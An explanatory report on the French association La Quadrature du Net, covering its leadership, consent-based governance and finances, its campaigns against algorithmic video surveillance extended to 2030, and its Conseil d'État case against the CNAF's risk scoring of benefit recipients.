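# La Quadrature du Net: its leadership and its campaigns against algorithmic surveillance

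## Who founded La Quadrature du Net, who speaks for it and how it decides

La Quadrature du Net is a French association that defends civil liberties online, mainly against surveillance and censorship by states and companies. Five activists started it as a collective in 2008, and it became a registered association in 2013. It first campaigned for internet freedom, working on copyright enforcement, website blocking and net neutrality (the principle that network operators treat all traffic alike). A large part of its work now concerns surveillance. It opposes software that analyses surveillance camera footage, partly through Technopolice, its initiative against police technology. It has also gone to court with a coalition of other organisations to fight the scoring of benefit recipients. In 2025 it launched Hiatus, a coalition of critics of AI. It still works on internet freedom, and in its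 donation appeal of late 2026 it defends encrypted communications, calls for the big social networks to open up to competing ones, and complains that generative AI degrades access to knowledge and culture. Its name alludes to squaring the circle because, according to the association, nobody can control the flow of information online without harming public freedoms.

### The founders and the first campaigns

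Philippe Aigrain, Christophe Espern, Gérald Sédrati-Dinet, Benjamin Sonntag and Jérémie Zimmermann founded La Quadrature du Net in 2008, according to its *History*. They had met while campaigning against software patents and DADVSI, a 2006 copyright law that protected the digital locks on music and films. All but Espern were also among the nine founding members of the association formed in 2013, along with Benjamin Bayart, Laurent Chemla, Lionel Maurel, Yoann Spicher and Félix Tréguer. Most of the nine worked in computing, though Maurel was a librarian, and Spicher and Tréguer had been on the collective's staff.

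Aigrain (1949–2021), a computer scientist, essayist and poet, was president in the early years. He wrote *Sharing: Culture and the Economy in the Internet Age* and defended non-commercial copying between individuals. He argued that copyright law had long let people lend each other books and records, and that the greater effects of sharing online made it more legitimate. Zimmermann, an engineer, was the first spokesperson and did the job full time. In 2012 he received a Pioneer Award from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group.

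Bayart came to net neutrality as president of French Data Network, a non-profit internet provider that dates from 1992. Tréguer studies the political history of the internet. EJCAM, a journalism school in Marseille, describes him as a research associate at a centre of the CNRS, the French national research organisation, and as a member of La Quadrature du Net. His book *Technopolice* (2024) is about police surveillance and AI.

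The collective's first big fight was over the Hadopi law of 2009. The version parliament first passed would have let a new authority cut off the internet access of people who repeatedly shared files illegally, but the Conseil constitutionnel, which decides whether French laws conform to the Constitution, struck out that power. The collective then campaigned against ACTA, a treaty on counterfeiting and copyright, which the European Parliament rejected in 2012.

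According to La Quadrature du Net's *2025 Activity Report*, the association still had a case about Hadopi before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The EU's Court of Justice had weakened that case in April 2024, when it accepted that an authority may in principle match IP addresses to names without prior independent review. The association also takes complaints to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which can investigate and fine those who misuse personal data. In 2022, for example, it complained about the national database of passports and identity cards, and in 2025 it sent the CNIL evidence that police were using the database for purposes the law doesn't allow.

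### From a president to a Collège solidaire

A handful of people ran La Quadrature du Net in its first years as a registered association. Its *Statuts de l'association Loi de 1901* of April 2017 gave power to a bureau of two to five people, including a president and a treasurer. The association could have ordinary members, but only the founding members voted on who sat in the bureau. The bureau admitted and expelled members, adopted the budget and set the strategy, with advice from a council of researchers and other experts. The president had a casting vote and could sue in the association's name. The association's *Who are we?*, a page from this period that is still online, lists Bayart and Tréguer as co-presidents and Sonntag as treasurer.

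In 2018 the founders opened the association to about thirty new members, including activists who had long worked alongside them and people whose expertise they trusted. When La Quadrature du Net (2019) advertised for a coordinator the following year, it warned applicants that all of its roughly thirty members would share authority over the post.

The 2019 version of La Quadrature du Net's *Statuts de l'association Loi de 1901* replaced the president, the bureau and the separate voting rights of founders with the Collège solidaire, roughly a "college with joint responsibility". Any member who wants to take part for the long term may join it without election. The Collège runs the daily administration, represents the association before public authorities and declares its own composition to the prefecture, the local office of the state. Axel Simon signed for it in 2019, with Noémie Levain as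 treasurer.

La Quadrature du Net's current statutes, *Statuts de l'association Loi de 1901* (2024), keep this structure and add an explicit procedure for lawsuits. Benoît Piédallu signed them for the Collège, and Lou Malhuret signed as treasurer.

### How the members decide

To join La Quadrature du Net, a candidate must have worked regularly on the association's projects and must find one member to back the application. Paying a subscription is not enough. The members then have a month to consider the application, and the candidate joins unless someone raises a blocking objection. A member may also invite someone to join, and the same one-month period applies. Members who miss general assemblies without an excuse lose their membership, and the others may expel someone for more than nine months of inactivity, a conflict of interest or serious misconduct.

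Ordinary decisions follow the same logic, which the group calls consent. Someone makes a proposal, the others get a reasonable time to debate it, and it passes if no blocking objection remains at the end. Unanimous support isn't required, since a member can dislike a proposal without blocking it. Those who disagree agree to explain why and look for alternatives. The members and employees concerned settle most everyday matters themselves and record the discussion on an internal forum. Important matters must go to everyone, and whoever raises them must make sure that those likely to disagree have heard about them.

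The statutes don't define a blocking objection, so presumably the person who objects decides whether it blocks. That gives one person a lot of power in an association with few members, and the statutes limit it in two ways. First, when a decision is urgent and consent has failed, any member can take it to the Collège solidaire, which votes by simple majority if it is also divided. Those who voted for the winning option are then responsible for it. As a last resort, a general assembly can also hold a secret ballot if the matter is urgent and doing nothing would also be a problem. Second, members can be expelled for serious misconduct, which includes any attempt to paralyse the association for the long term. If an expulsion divides the members, it goes to a fifteen-day vote and needs more than 60%.

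Any member can propose a lawsuit, but the Collège solidaire decides whether to file it, again by the absence of a blocking objection. It then names a member or an employee to represent the association in court, to instruct a lawyer, or both. The person who represents La Quadrature du Net in court may therefore have had no vote on whether to sue.

Only the general assembly, which meets at least once a year, can approve the accounts, confirm who sits in the Collège, amend the statutes or dissolve the association. One sixth of the members, currently three people, can call an extra meeting.

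Campaigns usually start in a working group, which drafts a roadmap for the members to discuss. The AI group, for instance, formed in autumn 2023, and its roadmap was under discussion in April 2024, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Bilan d'activités 2024* (2025).

### Who speaks for it now

Nobody on the current staff list has the title of spokesperson, which Zimmermann once held. Salaried specialists do much of the public speaking. In July 2026, La Quadrature du Net's *About us* listed Bastien Le Querrec and Noémie Levain as legal experts, Marne Strazielle as communication director and Myriam Michel as manager, along with employees for research, technology and administration. The group's April 2025 list had Tréguer as research director, but he is not on the July 2026 list.

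The subjects Le Querrec speaks on include personal data law and the big platforms. On 25 March 2026 he testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence, mainly about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 9*, 2026). In 2018 the association had gathered 10,000 people behind five complaints against large technology companies, arguing that consent to advertising profiles is not free when access to the service depends on it. Eight years later he could point to a fine against Microsoft and one of more than €740 million against Amazon. A Luxembourg court had annulled the Amazon fine on procedural grounds ten days before the hearing. The other complaints had gone to the Irish regulator and produced nothing. He therefore asked for stricter enforcement of the existing law.

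He also asked for interoperability, which would let people on different social networks talk to each other as users of different email providers do. He was wary of the inquiry's theme, sovereignty, and argued that replacing American owners with French ones changes little if the business model stays the same.

Levain, the former treasurer, has spoken for the association on police surveillance and the analysis of camera images. Strazielle directs communication, where the association has been trying new formats. One is a light, fast campaign against a single bill, known internally as "yet another shitty law". Another is the livestream, which it used again in late 2026 for *Libérer INTERNET*, the launch of its donation campaign with the free-software association Framasoft.

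### Members, staff and money

La Quadrature du Net had 18 members on 31 December 2025, according to its activity report. Its *About us* page still gave 21 in July 2026, but the activity report's figure is preferable because it is dated. The association also had nine employees, or 8.5 full-time equivalents, on 31 December 2025. Members are unpaid.

The annual budget is around €500,000. Individual donations bring in between €230,000 and €260,000 a year, or roughly half. The "almost 60%" that also appears on *About us* seems to date from when the budget was smaller. Foundations supply most of the rest. The group's *Make a donation to La Quadrature* lists the Fondation pour le progrès de l'Homme, Un monde par tous, the Limelight Foundation, the Digital Freedom Fund and Civitates, with occasional support from EDRi, the European network of digital-rights groups. About 78% of spending goes on salaries.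 Donors get no tax deduction, because the tax authorities have twice refused it.

The Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropic network, funded the association for years but no longer does. Donations meanwhile stayed flat, and the association ended 2025 with a loss of €49,747.64, about a tenth of its budget.

La Quadrature du Net's funding rules make that gap harder to fill. Under its *Règlement financier* (2025), the association takes nothing from Big Tech and caps company donations at 20% of the budget in total and €10,000 a year from any one firm. It neither requests nor accepts French public subsidies, because it refuses to sign the "republican commitment contract" that a 2021 law attached to them, but it leaves room for European money and French research grants. It aims to get at most 40% of its budget from foundations, and at most 15% from any single one, but by its own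 account foundations recently supplied 50%. The target is not binding, but a new foundation grant large enough to cover the deficit would take the association further past it.

### Accountability and the choice of campaigns

The association has no president, so members have nobody to vote out when a campaign goes wrong. Under the statutes, the members are jointly responsible for whatever they adopt by consent. For them, this is clearly more democratic than the 2017 arrangement, in which the founders alone chose the leadership. The change matters less for everyone else. Donors fund about half the work but have no vote, and the published list of members is incomplete and consists largely of pseudonyms. The association does publish its statutes, balance sheets and annual reports, and in the reports it is frank about losses and abandoned projects.

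A second doubt concerns the balance between volunteers and staff. Formally, the members make the decisions and the employees carry them out, and an employee who wants to commit €1,000 or more needs a member's written approval. But La Quadrature du Net counted 679 hours of meetings, talks and conferences by its members in 2025, or about 38 hours each, not including their other work. Still, the employees are there every day and probably shape much of what reaches the members for decision. The association has been looking for ways to make some decisions more easily.

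La Quadrature du Net's choice of campaigns probably depends more on its capacity than on its voting rules. In 2024, after years of little success in swaying political decisions, it put most of its effort on camera surveillance into a public campaign. That year it published two articles on the EU's AI Act but did not follow it in detail. A good part of its agenda also depended on the government's timetable. In 2025 two bills it opposed came up at once, one on drug trafficking, which gave the intelligence services new powers, and one on transport, which extended the camera experiment. The association lacked the means to campaign against both, so it fought the first and only published analyses of the second. Of its 33 articles that year, 11 were filed under surveillance and the drug trafficking law, compared with five on camera analysis and three on AI.

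The association shelved a campaign for the right to live offline because of its workload, and its internal mapping of positions on ecology made no progress. It is therefore risky to infer its view of a subject from its silence. The deficit has further limited what it can work on. The association did not renew the fixed-term contract of the person in charge of research and campaigns on ecology, and it left its general assembly of April 2026 to decide whether to renew the equivalent post on AI.

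## Algorithmic video surveillance and the Paris Olympics law

Algorithmic video surveillance (AVS) is software that analyses surveillance camera images to detect chosen objects, behaviours or events and show staff where to look. Without it, staff can notice an incident as it happens only if they are watching the right screen. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, according to the official evaluation of AVS in France, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025).

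France first authorised algorithmic video surveillance (AVS) as an experiment, in a law passed for the 2024 Paris Olympics. La Quadrature du Net has fought the experiment from the start. Parliament has since extended it to 2030.

### From the camera to the operator

The supplier first trains the software on many short video clips, labelled to show which ones contain the event to be detected, such as a person falling. Staff then calibrate it for each camera by drawing the zones to watch in the picture and setting thresholds, such as the number of people per square metre.

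In the systems that France tested in 2024, cameras sent video to a server, where software analysed it in real time. If the software detected a crowd movement, such as people in a station suddenly starting to run, it sent the operator an alert with the camera, date, time and type of event. The alert didn't mark the part of the picture that had triggered it, so the operator had to find the cause. At SNCF, the operator could then check any of the 11,000 cameras in the Paris region's stations, including those without algorithmic surveillance, before deciding what to do. The software immediately deleted its working images, in which it had outlined people and objects.

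Facial recognition compares a face with stored images to establish who someone is, whereas AVS can report that a person has fallen without identifying them. Some techniques lie between the two, such as similarity search, which follows a person from camera to camera by the colour of their clothes or their general shape. Other programs, such as Briefcam, search recordings after the event. French law allows the police to use such programs in criminal investigations, under a judge's authority.

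La Quadrature du Net also opposes facial recognition. It considers live facial recognition in public one of the most sensitive applications of AVS, and expects the authorities to legalise it once people have got used to the milder forms. In June 2023 the Senate voted for a three-year trial, but the government thought it was too soon. The EU's AI Act also restricts police use of live facial recognition in public. The association does not see AVS without facial recognition as a compromise, because such systems install the infrastructure that facial recognition would need.

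### What Article 10 allows

Cities such as Nice and Marseille acquired AVS before any law dealt with it. In July 2022 the CNIL concluded that the police could not use it in public spaces without a specific law. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics supplied one, as an experiment until 31 March 2025. A decree of August 2023 lists the eight events that the software may detect:

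- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle going against the normal direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- an excessively dense crowd
- the start of a fire

The 2023 law allowed AVS only at sporting, recreational and cultural events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety, in the surrounding area, and on the public transport serving them. A threat to property was not enough. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use for at most a month at a time and publish the reasons. The software could not use facial recognition or biometric data, or connect to other files of personal data. An alert could not by itself justify a decision about an individual. The authorities normally had to inform the public, but people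 had no right to object to the analysis.

The interior ministry chose the suppliers through a single national tender. The national metrology laboratory tested five products, and the ministry gave technical quality 60% of the marks and price 40%. Wintics came first for the Paris region and for transport, Videtics for an area that includes the Riviera, and ChapsVision for most of the rest of the country. So the Paris police, SNCF and RATP, which runs much of the capital's public transport, all tested Wintics. Cannes, the only user outside the Paris region, tested Videtics, and nobody tested ChapsVision. The ministry also decided against drones, which the law allowed, and against software that keeps learning while in use. By early January 2025 the experiment had cost about €880,000.

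### Whether it is biometric

La Quadrature du Net considers AVS to be biometric surveillance even when it doesn't identify anyone. To detect a fall, the software has to pick out a body and interpret its position, and it does this to everyone who passes. The left-wing deputies who challenged the law in 2023 similarly argued that software could not detect some of the events without using biometric data, which the law prohibits.

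The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC* (2023) defines biometric data as physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. A running figure that the software outlines and then deletes doesn't obviously fit that definition. But the Conseil never checked the eight events one by one, because the decree did not yet exist. The Conseil left the government to make sure that software could detect them without biometric data.

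The two sides partly agree. The Conseil accepted that automated analysis lets the authorities learn considerably more from the same images, and it required special safeguards for that reason. The CNIL had already described AVS in 2022 as a change in both the degree and the nature of street surveillance. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether surveillance can legally count as biometric if it identifies nobody.

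The Conseil has the stronger argument, but its definition misses software that singles out a person without biometric data, for example by following a red coat through a station. Article 10 doesn't allow this, mainly because the software may only report the listed events. The government sets that list by decree, so the protection is weaker than an outright ban.

### Who decides what is abnormal

The association also objects that AVS lets the police decide which behaviour is abnormal. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) describes the software as searching for people who might be "suspect". In a dossier, La Quadrature du Net (2023) calls AVS a tool of mass surveillance and warns that it stigmatises part of the population.

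Officials say the law already prevents this. The government must get the CNIL's opinion before it sets the list of events, and each event must present a risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The Conseil constitutionnel accepted these rules, noting that the courts can review the list. The Comité d'évaluation adds that the chosen software cannot analyse emotions or sort people into categories.

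The association's objection seems overstated for these eight events, since a fire or a crush is a concern whatever the police consider normal behaviour. Still, the security services did much to shape the list, which came from a risk analysis by the Olympic intelligence centre with 25 public and private bodies. The people who calibrate the software also have a good deal of discretion, because for each camera they draw the forbidden area and decide when a crowd is too dense. They may do this fairly in some places and not in others.

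How much control operators have in practice is also a factual question. France's national human rights commission, the CNCDH, warned in June 2024 that people tend to follow a machine's alerts, so operators would carry out its suggestions rather than check them. The bare alerts used in 2024 may have reduced this risk, since operators had to work out for themselves what the software had detected. A system that highlighted the person concerned would be more convenient but would probably increase the risk.

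### The campaign and the complaints

In March 2023 the association joined an open letter in which 38 organisations asked deputies to reject the measure, then Article 7 of the bill. After parliament passed the law, La Quadrature du Net sent the Conseil constitutionnel a submission against it. The Conseil upheld the measure, now Article 10, on 17 May 2023, with one reservation. The text said that a prefect "may" end an authorisation whose conditions are no longer met, and the Conseil ruled that the prefect must do so immediately.

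The first authorisations came in April 2024. In May 2024, La Quadrature du Net launched a public campaign with a brochure, posters and Attrap'Surveillance, a social media account that searches the prefects' published decisions for new surveillance measures. The campaign is part of Technopolice, which gives local groups a forum and a shared platform for documents.

The Technopolice group in Marseille found information about Prevent, a largely EU-funded project in which SNCF and RATP took part. Its software looks for abandoned luggage and then for the person who left it. The association complained to the CNIL that the project had no legal basis. It said the systems had been running for months in two large Paris stations, and more recently in Marseille. The Comité d'évaluation reports that SNCF and RATP cancelled the operational tests planned for 2024 because the new law didn't allow them. Both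 accounts could be true if the systems ran before the cancellation.

La Quadrature du Net filed a second complaint on 31 July 2024, during the Olympics. According to its *Plainte contre un traitement de vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (2024), the Paris police chief signed an order on 25 July allowing AVS at eleven sites from the next day, but published it only on the evening of 30 July. Because the law requires publication, the association argued that the police had used AVS unlawfully for the first days of the Games. It asked the CNIL to inspect the system and penalise the police. It is unclear what the CNIL did with the complaint.

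The association pointed out that most authorisations since April had come too late for anyone to challenge them in court, although the Conseil had counted urgent court action among the safeguards when it upheld the law. This complaint is narrower than the association's general case against AVS, but harder to answer. The evaluators later found that the authorities had broadly respected the procedure, but the Paris police had not told the evaluators in time about some of the Olympic sites either.

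### What the evaluation found

Article 10 required an evaluation before the experiment ended. The Comité d'évaluation had an independent chair and two groups of members. One group consisted of members of parliament, a mayor and experts in data protection, technology and civil liberties, and the other represented the users, including the police, SNCF and RATP. The committee settled its protocol on 25 July 2024, the day before the Games opened. Its members visited control rooms, questioned operators and suppliers, and heard from La Quadrature du Net, but the figures came from the users.

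Between 19 April and the end of December 2024, the users ran AVS at 33 events. The experiment covered about 70 places and 800 cameras at its widest. The software did broadly well at detecting intrusions, movement against the flow and dense crowds. Its results were uncertain for crowd movements, uneven for abandoned objects and firearms, and very poor for fires and people on the ground.

Alerts about intrusions and movement against the flow were the most useful to operators. Alerts about dense crowds were less useful, even though the software detected such crowds fairly well. AVS led to very few interventions. During the Games, so many police and soldiers were present that the software added little, and the Paris police equipped fewer than ten cameras with it at most sites. It was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where the cameras watched a closed-off riverbank opposite the venue.

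These results have limitations. The events that the software missed are hard to count because someone would have to review all the footage. Performance also depended heavily on calibration, which users had little time to do, and almost all the evidence concerns Wintics.

The committee concluded that AVS had limited but real operational value, and that the system as tested did not infringe public freedoms in its design or use. It also found that the public had not been adequately informed. It said the choice to abandon AVS, extend it or make it permanent was political and outside its remit. The association can therefore cite the report to support its doubts about effectiveness, but hardly to support its claim that this experiment violated people's rights.

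### An experiment extended to 2030

The association's other main argument is that the experiment was never a real one, and that the authorities are making AVS permanent by "small steps", each too modest to provoke a proper debate. Part of this is uncontroversial, since the French Constitution allows experimental laws and the Conseil constitutionnel describes them as a possible prelude to general use. But in 2023 the Conseil also said that parliament must draw conclusions from the evaluation, taking AVS's effectiveness into account, before making it permanent, and that the Conseil could then review the law again. The disagreement is therefore mainly a factual one about whether parliament is waiting for the evidence.

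The first attempt to extend the experiment was an amendment, tabled in the Assemblée nationale, to a bill on transport security. It would have prolonged the experiment to the end of 2027, on the grounds that SNCF and RATP had only had the software since spring 2024 and needed more time to organise their response to alerts. On 24 April 2025, the Conseil constitutionnel struck down the extension because it was not linked, even indirectly, to the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The decision was procedural and did not address the merits of AVS. The experiment had already expired on 31 March.

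In February 2026, parliament adopted the law on the 2030 Winter Games, which revived the AVS trial until 31 December 2027. Supporters again argued that the first trial had been too short. A 2025 Sénat review had found the results too limited to justify either making AVS permanent or abandoning it, and had leaned towards an extension. In committee at the Assemblée nationale, one supporter of the extension approved of its ending before the 2030 Games, arguing that experiments should not go on forever.

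A few months later the government tabled an amendment to a public order bill in the Assemblée nationale to move the end date to 31 December 2030. Green deputies tried to keep the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that AVS works. On 21 July 2026 parliament adopted the version of the bill drawn up by a joint committee of the two chambers, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Réponses immédiates aux phénomènes troublant l'ordre public, la sécurité et la tranquillité* (2026). The law's nickname, RIPOST, comes from that title. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). It then appeared in the official gazette, as Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d'azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026) reported. Article 50 extends AVS to 31 December 2030.

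The law also widens the experiment. According to La Quadrature du Net, the authorities may now use AVS around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety, even when no event is taking place. An authorisation can last three months instead of one, and prefects can renew it for as long as the threat continues. The interior minister chooses the buildings by order, and in September 2026 the list was still unknown. The association fears near-permanent surveillance that could reach any French town.

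So far, the association's prediction has largely proved correct. Parliament has extended the experiment twice and widened it, although its own reviewers found the evidence inconclusive. In 2023 the Conseil constitutionnel had relied partly on the restriction to particular events and on the one-month limit, and the new law relaxes both. AVS still has an end date, though, and its supporters can fairly say that a few months of testing were not enough to judge it, an argument that will be harder to make in 2030.

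### The court cases

The association won its clearest victory in the winter of 2024–25, when an administrative court annulled the use of Briefcam software by Moirans, a town near Grenoble. The Comité d'évaluation reports that on 5 December 2024 the CNIL ordered the interior ministry and six other municipalities to correct breaches in their use of the software. The CNIL had also learned that police had used Briefcam's facial recognition function in one investigation.

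La Quadrature du Net asked the courts to end Marseille's contract for "intelligent" video surveillance, but neither court that heard the case decided whether the system was legal. The administrative court refused the request in June 2023, reasoning that, even if the system were excessive, the contract was at such an early stage that continuing it did not clearly harm the public interest. On 14 October 2024 the appeal court annulled that judgment, but only because the contract had already ended by the time of the first ruling.

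Although Article 10 authorises AVS, it has also helped opponents of the technology in other settings. Because it allows the software only for specific purposes, other uses are now harder to defend. In June 2024 the urgent applications judge of the Conseil d'État relied partly on this when rejecting a request from Veesion, whose software looks for suspicious gestures in shops. Veesion had challenged the CNIL's finding that its product did not comply with the law. An amendment to the RIPOST bill would have legalised such software, but the joint committee removed it.

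La Quadrature du Net says that shops continue to install the software on a massive scale, and it encourages customers to complain to the manager and the CNIL. It has also said that the police, local authorities and transport operators have hundreds of illegal AVS systems. The official evaluators gave no such number, but they also found signs that some local authorities were still using unlawful systems.

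## The scoring of people who receive family benefits

The CNAF, France's national family allowance fund, gives every household that receives its benefits a risk score between 0 and 1. Its local offices, the CAFs, use the scores to choose whom to check. La Quadrature du Net calls the rating a "suspicion score". With 24 other organisations, it is asking the Conseil d'État to end the scoring.

### What the score predicts

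The score estimates the risk that a household has received at least €600 too much over at least six months, according to the CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026*. Such an overpayment is not the same as fraud, which requires intent. Many people misunderstand which income they have to declare. In 2024, only 7% of the checks that CAFs made because of the score found fraud.

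The model does not look for underpayments, although a quarter of the money corrected by CAF checks is owed to recipients. The CNAF's reason is that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments.

To build the current model, the CNAF's statisticians used 12,000 files that CAFs had checked at random. They looked for characteristics that were more common among households with large, long-running overpayments. Every month the CNAF applies the resulting formula to the data it already holds on family, income and benefits. The CNAF pays 13.8 million households and, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), analyses the data of more than 32 million people.

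Inspectors then receive a list of files with the highest scores at the top. They also use other information and plan home visits to limit travel, so they don't simply work down the list. Since March 2026 they have had to leave at least 24 months between two checks of this kind, up from 12 or 18.

The CNAF stresses that the score led to 166,000 checks in 2024, less than 1% of the total. But 92% of that total were automatic corrections after data exchanges with bodies such as the unemployment agency. The score led to 46% of on-site checks, which are the most intrusive.

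### How the calculation works

The CNAF uses logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Each variable describes something about the household, such as whether it includes a child over 19, and has a coefficient. A positive coefficient raises the score and a negative one lowers it. The program adds the coefficients that apply to a constant, and converts the total, *z*, into a score:

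score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Coefficients are hard to interpret directly, so statisticians usually convert them into odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A variable's odds ratio is the exponential of its coefficient, and the variable multiplies the odds by that number. For example, a coefficient of 0.69 gives an odds ratio of about 2.

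A household with a score of 0.10, for example, has odds of 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.11. A variable with an odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.22, and the score becomes 0.22 / 1.22, or about 0.18, which is slightly less than double. The CNAF's term for odds ratios, "risk multipliers", therefore slightly exaggerates their effect.

The model in use since January 2026 has two sets of odds ratios. One is for the months before the CNAF began pre-filling income declarations with data from employers and social security bodies, which it did nationwide in March 2025. The other is for the months since. The final score is an average of the two results, weighted by the number of months that each covers in the past two years. The first set will disappear in March 2027. These are some of the published values:

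| Situation of the household | Before pre-filling | After pre-filling |
|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Total benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| RSA (minimum income benefit) above €560 a month | 1.8 | not used |
| At least two changes in RSA entitlement in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Repeatedly corrected pre-filled income downwards, unverified | not used | 2.9 |
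| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| File managed by a professional guardian | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each figure compares the household with an otherwise identical one in a reference group, such as households that don't receive the benefit. Income itself makes little difference until it approaches twice the minimum wage. Poorer households get high scores mainly because of the benefits they receive.

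### The older code and the 2023 analysis

None of this was public when the association began its research. La Quadrature du Net (2022) asked the CNAF for the full list of variables, with their coefficients and odds ratios. The CNAF refused to release the version then in use. In December 2022 the commission that rules on access to official documents accepted the refusal, on the grounds that the system could uncover fraud. In March 2023 the CNAF released part of the code of older versions, which let the association study the variables of the 2010 and 2014 models.

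La Quadrature du Net published its analysis on 27 November 2023. The deputy Couturier wrote in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, a written question to the government, that the association had found coefficients ranging from −0.81 to +0.89. A single variable could therefore multiply the odds by about 0.44 to 2.4. The association concluded that the scoring discriminated against the poorest people. In the 2014 model, having recently been widowed, divorced or separated had an odds ratio of 1.85. The model also counted how often people had logged on to the CAF website and how many emails they had sent.

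The association also used the old code to simulate the scores of different households. This is a good way to test how a formula treats people, because the researcher can change one characteristic and leave the rest alone. But it does not measure how many real households resemble the invented ones, and an unusual combination of characteristics can produce a striking score that hardly anyone has. It also cannot show whom inspectors check, since that also depends on their own choices and on how far down the list each CAF goes. The code was also out of date, as the CNAF had replaced the 2014 model from late 2019, four years before the association published its analysis.

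### The case and the claim of disproportion

In October 2024, 15 organisations took the CNAF to the Conseil d'État (case no. 498440). La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) lists the AADJAM, which helps young people obtain their rights, as one of them. The others include Amnesty International France, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and groups that represent disabled people, migrants and the unemployed. The organisations had asked the CNAF to stop the scoring, and they want the court to annul the CNAF's refusal.

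The coalition first claims that the scoring is out of proportion to its purpose. In La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, a brief of December 2025, it argues that this purpose is to find overpayments, whereas the CNAF maintains that it is to fight fraud. The coalition considers finding overpayments too weak a reason to analyse such detailed data about millions of people. It suggests that the CNAF could instead check people at random, or have staff identify patterns of serious fraud.

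The CNAF answered that its variables were directly linked to the purpose and that the score made checks more effective. It has since removed many of the variables that were hardest to defend. The 2026 model has 17 variables for the earlier months and 11 for the later ones, and it does not use logins, phone calls, previous checks or past disputes. The CNAF says it needs a way to set priorities because it has a limited number of inspectors.

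The complaint about irrelevant data is therefore stronger against the older models. It is less clear whether the scoring is effective enough to justify the intrusion. In the random sample, 18% of files contained an overpayment of the kind the model predicts, so random checks would find a fair number. The CNAF plans to compare the model with random selection and with checking the households that receive the most money, which would be the best evidence on whether it needs the score.

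The coalition also relies on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect people. The CNAF replies that inspectors decide whom to check, and that 37% of people with scores above 0.9 had not had a check within 12 months. The coalition draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures, because CAFs checked 28% of people with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 but 63% of those above 0.9. The coalition also quotes minutes of the CNAF's ethics committee, according to which inspectors check almost all files in the top 1%.

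The CNAF also answers that a check merely requires people to reply to an inspector. This is hard to accept, because inspectors may examine documents and question the neighbours during a home visit. It is less clear whether the decision is "solely" automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The coalition's chances on this point probably depend on whether the Conseil d'État treats a ranked list the same way.

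### Indirect discrimination

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The coalition's best evidence comes from the CNAF itself. In October 2025 the fund's statisticians gave its ethics committee a study of who received high scores and who was checked. Some of the coalition's members sit on the committee, and the coalition filed the study with the court. It includes these figures for the previous model:

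| Group | Share of all households | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of score-based checks in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive RSA | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receive in-work benefit | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| Single parents | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Single mothers | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| One adult, of foreign nationality | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Receive benefit for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |

Unlike the simulations, these figures describe real households and checks. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief of 30 January 2026, the CNAF told the court that the study was neither reliable nor significant. But the statistics are the CNAF's own and cover all recipients in 2024.

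The CNAF's more serious defence is that some groups have more overpayments. Benefits that depend on income are the easiest to get wrong, and poorer people receive more of them. The CNAF adds that any other method would also affect some people more than others. Random selection, for example, would lead to more checks on households with no income, which have less to declare and so make fewer mistakes. The coalition responds that the state made the rules complicated and cannot use that to justify discrimination.

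The CNAF's figures only partly support its defence. *Modèle DMDE 2018*, the CNAF's table of the previous model's variables, gives the results of the random checks behind that model. About 19% of single-parent families had a large, long overpayment, compared with roughly 11% of all households. By that measure, single parents made up some 31% of the households with such overpayments, but they underwent 49% of the score-based checks in 2024. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures are years apart. Still, one would expect such a gap when inspectors concentrate on the very top of a ranking, because a moderate difference in risk then becomes a large difference in checks. The CNAF acknowledges that the effect would weaken if inspectors went further down the list.

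The Défenseur des droits, the French rights ombudsman, submitted observations to the court on 3 October 2025. It accepted that managing public money well and fighting fraud were legitimate aims. But it found that the CNAF had not provided enough information to show that checking protected groups more often was necessary and appropriate, and had not proved that there was no indirect discrimination.

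La Quadrature du Net has since said that the ombudsman "confirmed" serious discrimination, which goes further than the passages the coalition quotes. The difference may not matter much in court, because French law only requires claimants to present facts that suggest discrimination. The defendant must then justify its practice. The ombudsman thought the coalition had presented such facts for indirect discrimination. The CNAF argues that the rule doesn't apply because the case has no identified victims. If the Conseil d'État rejects that argument, the CNAF could lose for failing to prove that its practice is justified.

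### Single parents and direct discrimination

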